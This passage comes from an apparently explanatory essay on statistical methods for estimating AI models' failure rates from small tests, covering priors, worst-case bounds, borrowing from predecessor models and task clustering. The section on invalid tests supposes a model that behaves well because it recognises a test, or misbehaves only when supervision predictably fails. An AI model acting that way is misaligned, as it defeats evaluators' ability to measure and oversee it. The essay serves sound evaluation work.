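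A strong prior gets around this, but the test then changes the estimate little. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b+t₀. An engineer who needs a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must start with b = 999,000. That means believing before the test that the median is 999,000 hours, which the test raises by only a tenth of a percent.

Littlewood and Strigini then consider whether a successful track record could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced n satisfactory products out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will be satisfactory is (n+1)/(n+2). For an AI developer whose last five models all met their safety target, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth will not. Even 6/7 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old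 ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A track record and a clean test together are better evidence than either alone, but in their view not dramatically better.

When testing cannot show that a system meets a strict reliability target, engineers can sometimes show that a looser target is enough, as they did in licensing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the reactor's protection software was originally meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands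 without a failure give 99% confidence in that lower target, and representative tests after licensing did support it with high confidence. An AI developer could similarly add safeguards outside the model, so that the safety case can tolerate a higher failure rate in the model itself.

### Taking the worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Evaluators usually do not know enough to choose between a = 1 and a = 0.1. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, so the evaluators report the least favourable result that any of those priors gives.

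Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst-case chance that the next run is a failure. Suppose an evaluator gives probability 1−x to a failure rate of at most y, where x is the remaining doubt. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1−x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on a rate of 100%. The chance of failure is then x + y − xy. With y = 0.05% and 99% confidence (x = 1%), this is 1.05%, nearly all of which comes from the doubt.

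One clean run rules out a failure rate of 100%. The worst case then puts the doubt at a rate high enough to raise the average but low enough that the test could plausibly have shown no failures. After 50 clean runs, that rate is about 2%, at which 50 clean runs would still happen 36% of the time. The table gives the worst-case chance that the next run will fail, from calculations by Bishop and colleagues.

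| Clean runs | 90% confident that the rate is below 0.05% | 99% confident that the rate is below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

Here, unlike with the beta priors, the two evaluators end up agreeing. But neither can get below 0.05%, however many clean runs they see, because neither stated any belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues offer a way past this limit for an evaluator who gives some probability to the system having no faults. If the evaluator assigns 50 of the 90 percentage points to a failure rate of exactly zero, the figure after 1,000 clean runs drops to 0.019%. They think an expert can reasonably hold such a belief about a simple system with formal proofs of correctness. A frontier model is not such a system, so the option is probably of little use here.

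*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the approach to self-driving cars and to a different quantity, the probability that the failure rate is below a required bound. It calculates how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical answer, by the rule of three, is 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

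The worst prior puts the doubt just above the required bound p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable rate. If c is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, the number of clean runs needed is about

ln(19 × (1−c)/c) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Suppose an AI evaluator wants 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If the evaluator can defend 90% confidence that it fails at most once in 100,000, about 755 clean runs are enough. With 10% confidence, it takes about 5,190, against 2,995 by the classical method.

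The reduction in required miles depends on no deaths occurring. For a stricter bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor with 90% confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death under the formula. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles, about twenty times as many and more than three times the requirement under a uniform prior.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a given number of future runs will all be clean. After 1,000 clean runs, if the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 was 90%, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 runs is at most 12% by this formula. If the prior confidence was 50%, the chance is at most 25%. These figures lie between the 7% and 50% from the beta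 priors, and each depends on a single prior belief that others can examine and dispute.

The most conservative prior for one quantity is generally not the most conservative for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other produces unjustified optimism. In the example with 50 clean runs and 99% prior confidence, the most conservative prior for predicting the next run puts the remaining 1% of probability on a failure rate of 2%. Reusing that prior to find the probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.1% gives 0.4%. The correct worst case is 1.0%, which comes from putting the remaining 1% on a failure rate just above 0.1%.

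In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or miss a real danger. They found that logs that count failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Small departures from the assumption that runs are independent can also change the results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

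Whether to report the worst case depends on the purpose of the estimate. A regulator deciding whether the evidence compels acceptance has good reason to want the worst case. When comparing risks, it seems better to me to be "candid than conservative", as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises, because comparisons need the most credible estimate of each risk.

### When the test itself may be invalid

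Every figure so far assumes that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong, and when the chance of that is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide. They applied this reasoning to risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

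The law of total probability puts this in a formula:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model has 331 clean runs. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.3%. But suppose the evaluator also sees a 5% chance that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and thinks it would fail in 20% of real uses in that case. The probability of failure in a real use is then

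0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.3%

That is more than four times the original estimate, and over three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the test was invalid. Three million runs without a failure would reduce the first term to almost zero, but the estimate would still be 1.0%.

OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is a concern with Astra. It could explain why Astra behaved worse in AISI's simulations than in OpenAI's own test, but so could the differences between the tasks. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes a more troubling possibility. An AI system that intends to subvert human supervision may misbehave only on the rare occasions when supervision will predictably fail. Ordinary testing with small samples can't measure such behaviour directly.

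The 5% and the 20% are illustrative, and in practice both would be judgements. An evaluator can at least show how much depends on them, keeping the 0.3% for a valid test:

| Chance that the test was invalid | True rate 5% if invalid | True rate 20% if invalid | True rate 50% if invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

Littlewood and Strigini suggested a cruder version in 1993. They advised engineers to estimate the probability that a key assumption holds and, if nothing better is available, to assume the system fails whenever the assumption is false. In the example this gives 5.3%, which is an upper limit for anyone who accepts the 5% and the 0.3%.

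The 5% must be the evaluator's probability after the clean runs, which may differ greatly from the probability before them. A model that hides its behaviour in every test is certain to produce 331 clean runs. Under a uniform prior and a valid test, that result has a probability of only 1 in 332, so an evaluator who initially thought it 5% likely that the model was hiding its behaviour would now think it 95% likely. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, a clean test is much less surprising, and the probability of hiding rises only from 5% to 9%. The clean runs are evidence for both a very safe model and an invalid test, and the prior largely determines how much they support each.

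Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in a problem about two cities. A company has driven its cars in City A without a death and wants to show that they are safe in City B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, 69 million death-free miles in A are enough, and the company needs none in B. If the assessor is only 99% certain, the company also needs about 19 million death-free miles in B, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million. Beyond a certain point, more death-free miles in A increase the number needed in B, because an almost perfect record in A makes it more likely that A is the easier city. If A is the test and B is deployment, the evaluator needs test runs that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

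## Choosing a prior and checking whether it decides the answer

The prior continues to affect the estimate as long as testing produces no failures, no matter how many runs are added. Once there are failures, the data eventually outweigh the prior, and an evaluator using a beta prior can calculate how soon.

### Counting a prior in runs

Suppose a model's predecessor failed once in 38 runs. If an evaluator started with a uniform prior and treats those runs as evidence about the new model, the prior for the new model is Beta(2, 38), which has a mean of 5%. The new model then fails in 6 of 20 runs. The posterior is Beta(8, 52), with a mean of 13%, less than half the observed failure rate of 30%.

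The posterior mean, (a+k)/(a+b+n), is a weighted average of the observed share and the prior mean:

posterior mean = n/(n+a+b) × observed share + (a+b)/(n+a+b) × prior mean

Here the data get a weight of 20/60 and the prior 40/60, and a third of 30% plus two thirds of 5% is 13.3%. Statisticians call a+b, the prior's weight in runs, its *effective sample size*. Beta(2, 38) counts as 40 runs, twice as many as the evaluator has made on the new model. If the new model goes on failing in 30% of its runs, the estimates (with 95% intervals) develop like this:

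| Runs | Weight on the data, Beta(2, 38) | Estimate, Beta(2, 38) | Estimate, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 13% (6% to 23%) | 32% (15% to 52%) |
| 200 | 83% | 26% (20% to 32%) | 30% (24% to 37%) |
| 2,000 | 98% | 29.5% (28% to 32%) | 30% (28% to 32%) |

After 20 runs, the interval from the Beta(2, 38) prior doesn't include the observed share. To reduce a prior's weight to 5%, an evaluator needs 19 times as many runs as the prior's effective sample size. That means 760 runs for Beta(2, 38) and 38 for the uniform prior.

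Old data usually deserve much less weight than the same amount of new data. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses a drug trial that had only six patients on placebo because the investigators could draw on eight earlier trials. Those trials had 513 placebo patients, but the share who improved ranged from 12% to 37%. With that much variation between trials, the 513 patients provide only about as much information as 36 to 38 new ones. A set of 500 runs on a developer's older models could easily require a similar reduction in weight.

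For priors that are not beta distributions, the effective sample size depends on the method used to calculate it. Two older methods, applied to the same close approximation of the prior from those eight trials, give 26 and 91. Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a consistency test, which requires the effective sample size to grow by exactly N, on average, after N more observations. Their own measure, which gives the 36 to 38, passes this test, but the two older methods fail it.

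### When the data take over

The *Bernstein-von Mises theorem* is the general result behind the table. Under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. This distribution is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. For a failure rate, that estimate is the observed share of failures, and the variance is θ(1−θ)/n. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior, so with enough data, evaluators who started with different priors end up with nearly the same interval. A 95% credible interval then also has about 95% coverage.

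Small evaluations can break every one of the theorem's conditions:

- **Enough data.** The theorem describes a limit and gives no number of runs at which it starts to hold. In the example, 20 runs were far too few and 200 still left a gap of four percentage points.
- **A true value inside the allowed range.** *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) lists this among the key assumptions and studies what happens without it. A failure rate of exactly zero is at the edge of the range. After n clean runs, a uniform prior gives a posterior that is highest at zero and falls away from there, and it never turns into a bell curve, however large n is. A rate slightly above zero satisfies the condition, but at a rate of 0.1% even 1,000 runs produce only about one failure.
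- **Positive prior density at the true value.** If an evaluator's prior rules out rates above 10%, the estimate will stay below 10% even if the model fails every time.
- **An identifiable model.** Different parameter values must predict different data. Suppose the judge flags 30% of runs and nobody knows how often it flags harmless ones. The failure rate could be 30% with a perfect judge, or 10% with a judge that also flags 22% of the harmless runs. More runs cannot tell these apart.
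- **A fixed number of parameters.** An analysis with a separate failure rate for every task gains a parameter with each new task, and priors for many parameters at once bring problems of their own.

The theorem also assumes that the statistical model is correct, including, for the simple beta calculation, that the runs are independent. A few dozen runs are nearly always too few for the theorem to apply, so the evaluator has to choose the prior carefully.

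### Uniform, weakly informative and expert priors

After 6 failures in 20 runs, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give estimated failure rates of 32% and 31%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. It does matter when a test finds no failures. Both are common defaults for people who want the prior to have little influence on the estimate. However, using the uniform prior means assuming, before any testing, that the model is as likely as not to fail in more than half its runs. That assumption may be reasonable for a new attack range, but few people would make it about how often a chatbot sabotages its user.

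Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Don't Pass@k* that ranking models by posterior mean under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average score, provided every model has the same number of runs. In the simplest case, with k failures in n runs, the posterior mean is (k+1)/(n+2), which rises with k when n is fixed. If the models have different numbers of runs, the order can change. A model with 3 failures in 3 runs has a higher failure rate than one with 18 in 20, but its posterior mean is lower, at 80% compared with 86%.

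A *weakly informative* prior gives little probability to values that nobody finds plausible, but a modest amount of data can override it. Beta(1, 4), for example, has a mean failure rate of 20%, carries as much weight as five runs, and gives a 6% chance that the model fails more than half the time. After 6 failures in 20 runs, the estimated failure rate is 28%.

Expert priors start from someone's stated beliefs. Suppose a red teamer thinks the failure rate is as likely to be above 11% as below it, and is 95% sure that it is below 28%. Beta(2, 14) fits both statements, and after the 20 runs it gives 22%. It also has an effective sample size of 16, which the evaluator should tell the expert. Someone who would not trade 16 real runs for their own opinion has stated too narrow a range. (Asking experts how much harm a failure would cause is a harder exercise.)

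### Borrowing from an earlier model

Evaluators will be most tempted to base a prior on predecessor models, because those results are already available. Medical statisticians have long used data from old trials in the same way, and they have developed methods for giving those data less weight.

The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. If the old model had x failures and y other runs, and the evaluator's prior before those runs was Beta(c, d), the result is

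Beta(c + a₀x, d + a₀y)

as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out. With a₀ = 1 the old runs count fully, and with a₀ = 0 they don't count at all. For the predecessor with 1 failure in 38 runs, a₀ = 0.5 gives Beta(1.5, 19.5), and the estimate after the new model's 20 runs is 18% instead of 13%. The main criticism, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, is that nobody knows how to choose a₀.

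A *robust mixture prior* lets the new data help to decide. The evaluator puts a weight w on the prior from the old model and 1−w on a vague one, such as the uniform prior. After the test, the weight on the old model's prior becomes

w × f₁ / (w × f₁ + (1−w) × f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two priors gave in advance to the result that occurred. Beta(2, 38) gives 6 failures in 20 runs a probability of 0.32%, and the uniform prior gives it 4.8%. A weight of 75% on the old model therefore drops to 17%, and the estimate is 29%.

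For a single rate, an evaluator who can't decide between a weight of 75% and one of 60% gains nothing by putting a probability distribution on w, because only the average weight affects the answer. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) show this in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* and suggest picking from a short list, such as 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%.

The mixture works well when the failure rate jumps enormously from one model to the next. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made 12 runs on Zero Energy without breaking in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, so an evaluator who gave Sol's runs the same weight as Astra's would have estimated Astra's failure rate at 50%, with an interval from 31% to 69%. If the evaluator had used a mixture with 90% of its weight on the older model, Astra's results would have reduced that weight to about 0.002%, and the estimate would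 have been 93%, the same as from a uniform prior.

Moderate jumps are more dangerous because they can increase the weight on the old model. Suppose the new model in the running example fails in 3 of 20 runs instead of 6. That 15% failure rate is three times the mean of Beta(2, 38), the prior from its predecessor. But Beta(2, 38) still gives this result a probability of 6.7%, while the uniform prior gives it only 4.8% because it spreads its probability evenly over all 21 possible counts. The weight on the old model therefore rises from 75% to 81%, and the estimate is 10%, compared with 18% under a uniform prior alone.

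Clinical statisticians have found the same weakness. *WOW* (2025) gives an example in which methods that adapt the weight to the data still borrow too much from old results when they conflict with new ones. In *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, Pan (2026) simulated 82 scenarios 10,000 times each, using a design that allowed a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless treatment effective. When the old patients differed strongly from the new ones for unidentified reasons, the mixture prior reduced the weight on the old patients' data, but the rate of these false declarations still reached 10%.

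Pan also simulated two sets of old data with the same distribution of outcomes, one sound and the other with a known measurement error that nobody could correct. The mixture prior borrowed essentially the same amount from both, because the amount depends only on how well the old and new outcomes agree. He therefore recommends deciding whether old data are fit for use before looking at that agreement. The analyst first defines the target, lists how the old data depart from it, and then uses the data as they are, repairs them or leaves them out. A mixture or power prior sets the amount of borrowing only after these steps.

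For AI evaluations, the list would include the tasks, the judge, the computing budget and the elicitation. If an old test used a different judge and the transcripts survive, the evaluator can rescore them with the new judge. If it used a different mix of tasks and the results for each task survive, the evaluator can borrow from the old results within each type of task and reweight to match the new mix. If only a total survives, the evaluator should leave the old result out of the main estimate.

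The developer built the new model to be more capable, and this difference has no such repair. Placebo patients, by contrast, have no particular reason to improve from one trial to the next. Borrowing therefore tends to lower the estimate of a dangerous capability, which makes the new model look safer. Evidence from AI evaluations doesn't yet show how much borrowing is safe. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models on 30 questions, altered each model slightly, and used the originals' results as priors for ranking the altered versions. This improved the ranking when there were few new trials, but giving the old results too much weight made the ranking worse than under a uniform prior once more trials came in. The simulated updates were small and as likely to lower a model's ability as to raise it, so the experiment doesn't show how well borrowing would work after a large jump between generations.

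### The argument over subjective priors

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout so that the error bars reflect the benchmark results rather than the analyst's expectations. They concede that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but getting the best coverage and width requires knowing the true distribution of failure rates, and that information is usually missing or unreliable. They also object that a specific prior can be arbitrary and so bias the result. Incentives are a further problem in frontier evaluations, because a developer who wants a low estimate can get one by choosing Beta(2, 38), and the calculation will still look legitimate.

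The usual reply is that no prior is neutral. A uniform prior also expresses a belief, and sometimes a strange one. Leaving out what everyone knows about a model is a choice too, and with only 20 runs it can make the estimate much less accurate. Readers can at least inspect a stated prior. If they disagree with Beta(2, 38), they can substitute their own and redo the calculation in a minute, which they can't do with an unrecorded decision about which tasks to include.

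The reply is correct that a Bayesian analysis needs a prior, but that doesn't justify using any prior the analyst likes. The objection about incentives is the stronger one. To address it, the evaluator should write down the prior and the reasons for it before the runs begin, preferably with someone outside the developer's company involved, and should always show the result under a weak prior next to the result under the chosen one.

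### Testing the prior

An evaluator can partly check a prior before the first run by using a *prior predictive simulation*. A computer draws a failure rate from the prior, simulates a test at that rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show what the prior predicts, which is easier to judge than parameters like 2 and 38. With a Beta(2, 38) prior, 43% of simulated 20-run tests have no failures, and only 0.5% have six or more. With a uniform prior, 52% have ten or more. An evaluator who finds either prediction absurd should change the prior before any data can influence the choice.

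After the test, the same simulation helps detect a conflict between the prior and the data. Under Beta(2, 38), the chance of six or more failures in 20 runs was about 1 in 200, so six failures mean that either something unlikely happened or the predecessor was a poor guide.

The next step is to repeat the analysis with at least three priors that a reasonable person could defend. *RAndomized Clinical Trial Of NAfamostat Mesylate*, the report of a COVID-19 drug trial, did this because the investigators had only a few data points and expected the choice of prior to affect the conclusion seriously. They used one prior that took earlier results in full, one that discounted them by half, and a uniform one. For the model that failed in 6 of 20 runs, suppose a decision depends on whether its failure rate is above 20%:

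| Prior | Effective sample size | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 32% | 15% to 52% | 89% |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 31% | 14% to 52% | 87% |
| Weakly informative, Beta(1, 4) | 5 | 28% | 13% to 47% | 81% |
| Expert, Beta(2, 14) | 16 | 22% | 10% to 37% | 60% |
| Predecessor in full, Beta(2, 38) | 40 | 13% | 6% to 23% | 7% |
| Predecessor at half weight | 21 | 18% | 8% to 31% | 36% |
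| Mixture, 75% predecessor and 25% uniform | varies with the data | 29% | 9% to 51% | 75% |

The priors should differ in ways that could change the answer. The uniform, Jeffreys and Beta(1, 4) priors give similar results here, so an evaluator who showed only those three would make the estimate look more robust than it is.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a more systematic check. They raise the prior to a power α, which strengthens it if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1, and see how far the posterior moves. Then they do the same to the likelihood, which is like having more or fewer runs. For a beta prior, scaling gives another beta distribution:

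Beta(a, b) raised to the power α → Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

| α | Estimate after scaling the prior, Beta(2, 38) | Estimate after scaling the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

Strengthening the prior lowers the estimate, and strengthening the data raises it. Large shifts in opposite directions indicate that the prior and the data conflict. When the data are merely weak, the estimate comes mostly from the prior, so strengthening the prior changes it much more than strengthening the data does. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000 and sees no events in 100 observations. If the prior is Beta(1, 999), doubling its strength cuts the estimate from 0.091% to 0.048%, while doubling the data cuts it only to 0.083%.

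Their R package, priorsense, does this for complicated models by reweighting existing results instead of fitting the model again. It measures the distance between the original and altered posteriors and flags a sensitivity of 0.05 or more. For a standard normal distribution, that threshold corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. In the example, doubling α moves the estimate by 4.1 percentage points, nearly a whole standard deviation. After 2,000 runs, it still moves the estimate by about half a standard deviation, but that is now only half a percentage point. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore advise analysts to adapt the threshold to the size of change that would matter.

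One of their case studies shows why checking prior predictions is not enough. They predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which had seemed reasonable in preliminary predictive checks. But wrist circumference varies far less between people than abdomen circumference, so the same prior was much more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. Power-scaling revealed a conflict between the prior and the data, and scaling the prior properly changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86.

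A uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform, so it always passes a power-scaling check, even after a clean test, when the prior matters most. Power-scaling also can't shift a prior's location without changing its strength, which is another reason to try several priors. Repeatedly adjusting the prior until the warnings stop is a bad idea. Correcting the body-fat prior was reasonable because it was an accident, but a prior based on real knowledge may be worth keeping even when it conflicts with the data, provided the evaluator reports the conflict.

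### What to conclude when the answers differ

If every defensible prior leads to the same decision, the evaluator can report one and mention the others. In the example, the priors lead to different decisions. The chance that the failure rate exceeds 20% ranges from 7% to 89% depending on the prior, so the evaluator should say that 20 runs have not settled the question. Averaging the seven figures would hide the disagreement, and the average would depend on which priors were included.

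It is more useful to find the assumption that causes the difference, which here is the relevance of the predecessor. The evaluator can then calculate how much relevance it takes to change the answer. With a prior mean of 5%, the estimate falls below 20% if the prior counts for more than about 13 runs. Readers can then debate whether the old model's record is worth 13 runs of the new one. It probably isn't, because the actual result had only a 1-in-200 chance given that record. I would lead with the uniform prior or the mixture, and show the full-borrowing result as a comparison.

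The evaluator should also look for the cause of the conflict. The new model may be more dangerous than the old one, or the test may have changed, for example because the judge was lenient or the network was misconfigured. These explanations require different responses, and choosing a different prior can't establish which one is correct.

More runs would help too. If the model kept failing 30% of the time, then after 200 runs even the Beta(2, 38) prior would give a 98% chance that the rate is above 20%. If the budget doesn't cover 200 runs, someone has to decide while the priors still disagree, and the choice should depend on which mistake would be worse. A developer should not be able to rule out a dangerous capability by using a prior taken from a weaker model.

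## Allowing for repeated runs, related tasks and imperfect judges

We have calculated every interval so far as if runs were independent. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 tasks, runs each one ten times and counts 60 failures in 200 runs. The Wilson interval is 24% to 37%. But the model never failed on eight of the tasks, and on the other twelve it failed 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 times out of ten. After nine failures on one task, the evaluator learns almost nothing new from a tenth, so these 200 runs provide much less information about other tasks than 200 independent runs would.

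### How many independent runs the data are worth

Let μ be the average failure rate over all tasks of this kind, and σ² the variance of the individual tasks' rates around it. With T tasks and m runs on each, the variance of the observed share has two parts, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives for benchmark prompts:

variance = σ²/T + (μ(1−μ) − σ²)/(Tm)

The left-hand part comes from differences between tasks, and only more tasks can shrink it. Either more tasks or more runs can shrink the right-hand part, which comes from the model's inconsistency on a single task.

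The correlation between two runs on the same task is r = σ²/(μ(1−μ)). It is 0 if every task has the same failure rate, and 1 if the model always fails on some tasks and never on the others. For n = Tm runs in total, putting r into the variance formula gives the effective sample size:

n/(1 + (m−1)r)

To estimate r, the evaluator calculates the variance of the 20 observed shares, s² = 0.115, and removes the part due to chance variation within tasks. This gives σ² ≈ (m×s² − p(1−p))/(m−1) = 0.104, where p is the overall share of 30%. Dividing by p(1−p) = 0.21 gives r ≈ 0.5. The 200 runs therefore carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent runs. A Wilson interval for 30% of 36 runs goes from 18% to 46%, more than twice the width of the original interval.

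| Runs on each of 20 tasks | Effective sample size, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 5 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 183 | 40 | 22 |

However many runs the evaluator adds, the effective sample size cannot exceed T/r, which is 40 when r is 0.5. Spreading the same 200 runs over 40 tasks would raise the effective sample size from 36 to 67, so it is a better use of computing resources if the extra tasks exist. When each task takes months to build, as Zero Energy did, repeated runs may be the evaluator's only practical option.

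A common correction is the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of runs on the same task:

√(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − p)(yⱼ − p) over all ordered pairs of different runs on the same task)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Two runs on the same task add to the total when both fail or when neither does. In the example, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points, and the interval becomes 16% to 44%.

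Tasks can also be related to each other. If the 20 tasks were variations on five simulated networks, the network would be the unit to count, and the effective sample size could be much smaller than 36. For this reason METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, resamples whole families of tasks.

### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

The 200 runs are equivalent to 36 independent runs for estimating the rate on tasks like these. If the evaluator only wants the rate on these 20 tasks, differences between tasks no longer cause sampling error, because every repeat of the study would use the same tasks. The variance is then only the right-hand part of the formula, and the 200 runs are as precise as n/(1−r), or 400, independent runs on randomly drawn tasks. The interval is 26% to 35%.

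Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally separate these estimands in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They define *benchmark accuracy* as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* as its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. They tested their methods in simulations and on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

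The agency's summary, NIST's *New Report*, compares three ways to compute an interval on GPQA-Diamond. The *simple average* divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The *regression-free* method also averages the scores, but it accounts for several trials on each question. The last method fits a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. The point estimates look similar, while the widths differ:

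| Estimand | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | much wider than necessary | narrower | not shown |
| Generalized accuracy | valid but widest | narrower | narrowest |

Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. An evaluator who reports that one model is "significantly more dangerous" should therefore say whether the comparison applies to the benchmark or to the wider population.

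The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though the model provides some ways to check them. According to Arawjo, Keller and colleagues note that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method. Their results are better evidence about benchmarks with many questions than about a set of 20 long tasks.

A GLMM can also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (deciding whether an argument is valid). Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models answered each Penguins question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions, so Penguins has the higher r. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of generalized accuracy would gain relatively more from new questions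 on Penguins and from repeated runs on Formal Fallacies.

NIST also reports that the difficulty labels written by GPQA-Diamond's authors were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models. Evaluators who group tasks by how hard people find them should check that the groups also differ in difficulty for the model.

### How a hierarchical model shares information between tasks

The effective sample size corrects the interval for the average rate. An evaluator may also want an estimate for each task, but ten runs per task give wide intervals. Analysing each task separately leaves out evidence about the model from the other tasks, and pooling all the runs hides the differences between tasks. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between these approaches and has three layers.

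1. The number of failures on task t depends on that task's own failure rate θₜ, as in the simple calculation for one rate: kₜ ~ Binomial(m, θₜ), where "~" means "is drawn from".
2. The tasks' rates come from a common distribution: θₜ ~ Beta(dμ, d(1−μ)). Its mean is μ, and a larger d means that the rates lie closer together. The correlation r equals 1/(1+d).
3. Since nobody knows μ or d, each gets a prior, and the data from all the tasks update both.

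If μ and d were known, the estimate for a task would be (dμ + kₜ)/(d + m). This is the beta update again, with the common distribution as a prior that counts for d runs. The evaluator learns μ and d from the other tasks in the same test rather than from an earlier model.

The estimates move from each task's own share towards the overall mean, which statisticians call *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*. The amount depends on how much the tasks differ. With an average rate of 30%, the estimates after ten runs are:

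| Failures on the task | No pooling | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 94% | 67% | 36% |

The model hardly pools the tasks when r is 0.5, because they have little in common. When r is 0.01, ten failures out of ten count mostly as bad luck.

Importance sampling can fit the beta version in a few lines of code. It draws thousands of pairs of μ and d from their priors, calculates the probability of the observed counts given each pair, and resamples the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled values of μ is the credible interval for the average rate. Bowyer and colleagues provide Python code for this method.

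Many hierarchical models, including GLMMs, draw each task's *log-odds*, log(θ/(1−θ)), from a normal distribution. They can then include other influences on the result, such as the computing budget. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses such a model, with a separate term for each prompt, to account for repeated runs of the same prompt under different settings.

### Why the prior on the spread matters with few tasks

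Twenty tasks show fairly clearly how much tasks differ. In the running example, with the mean held at 30%, the results are roughly 400,000 times as probable if r = 0.5 as they are if r = 0.1.

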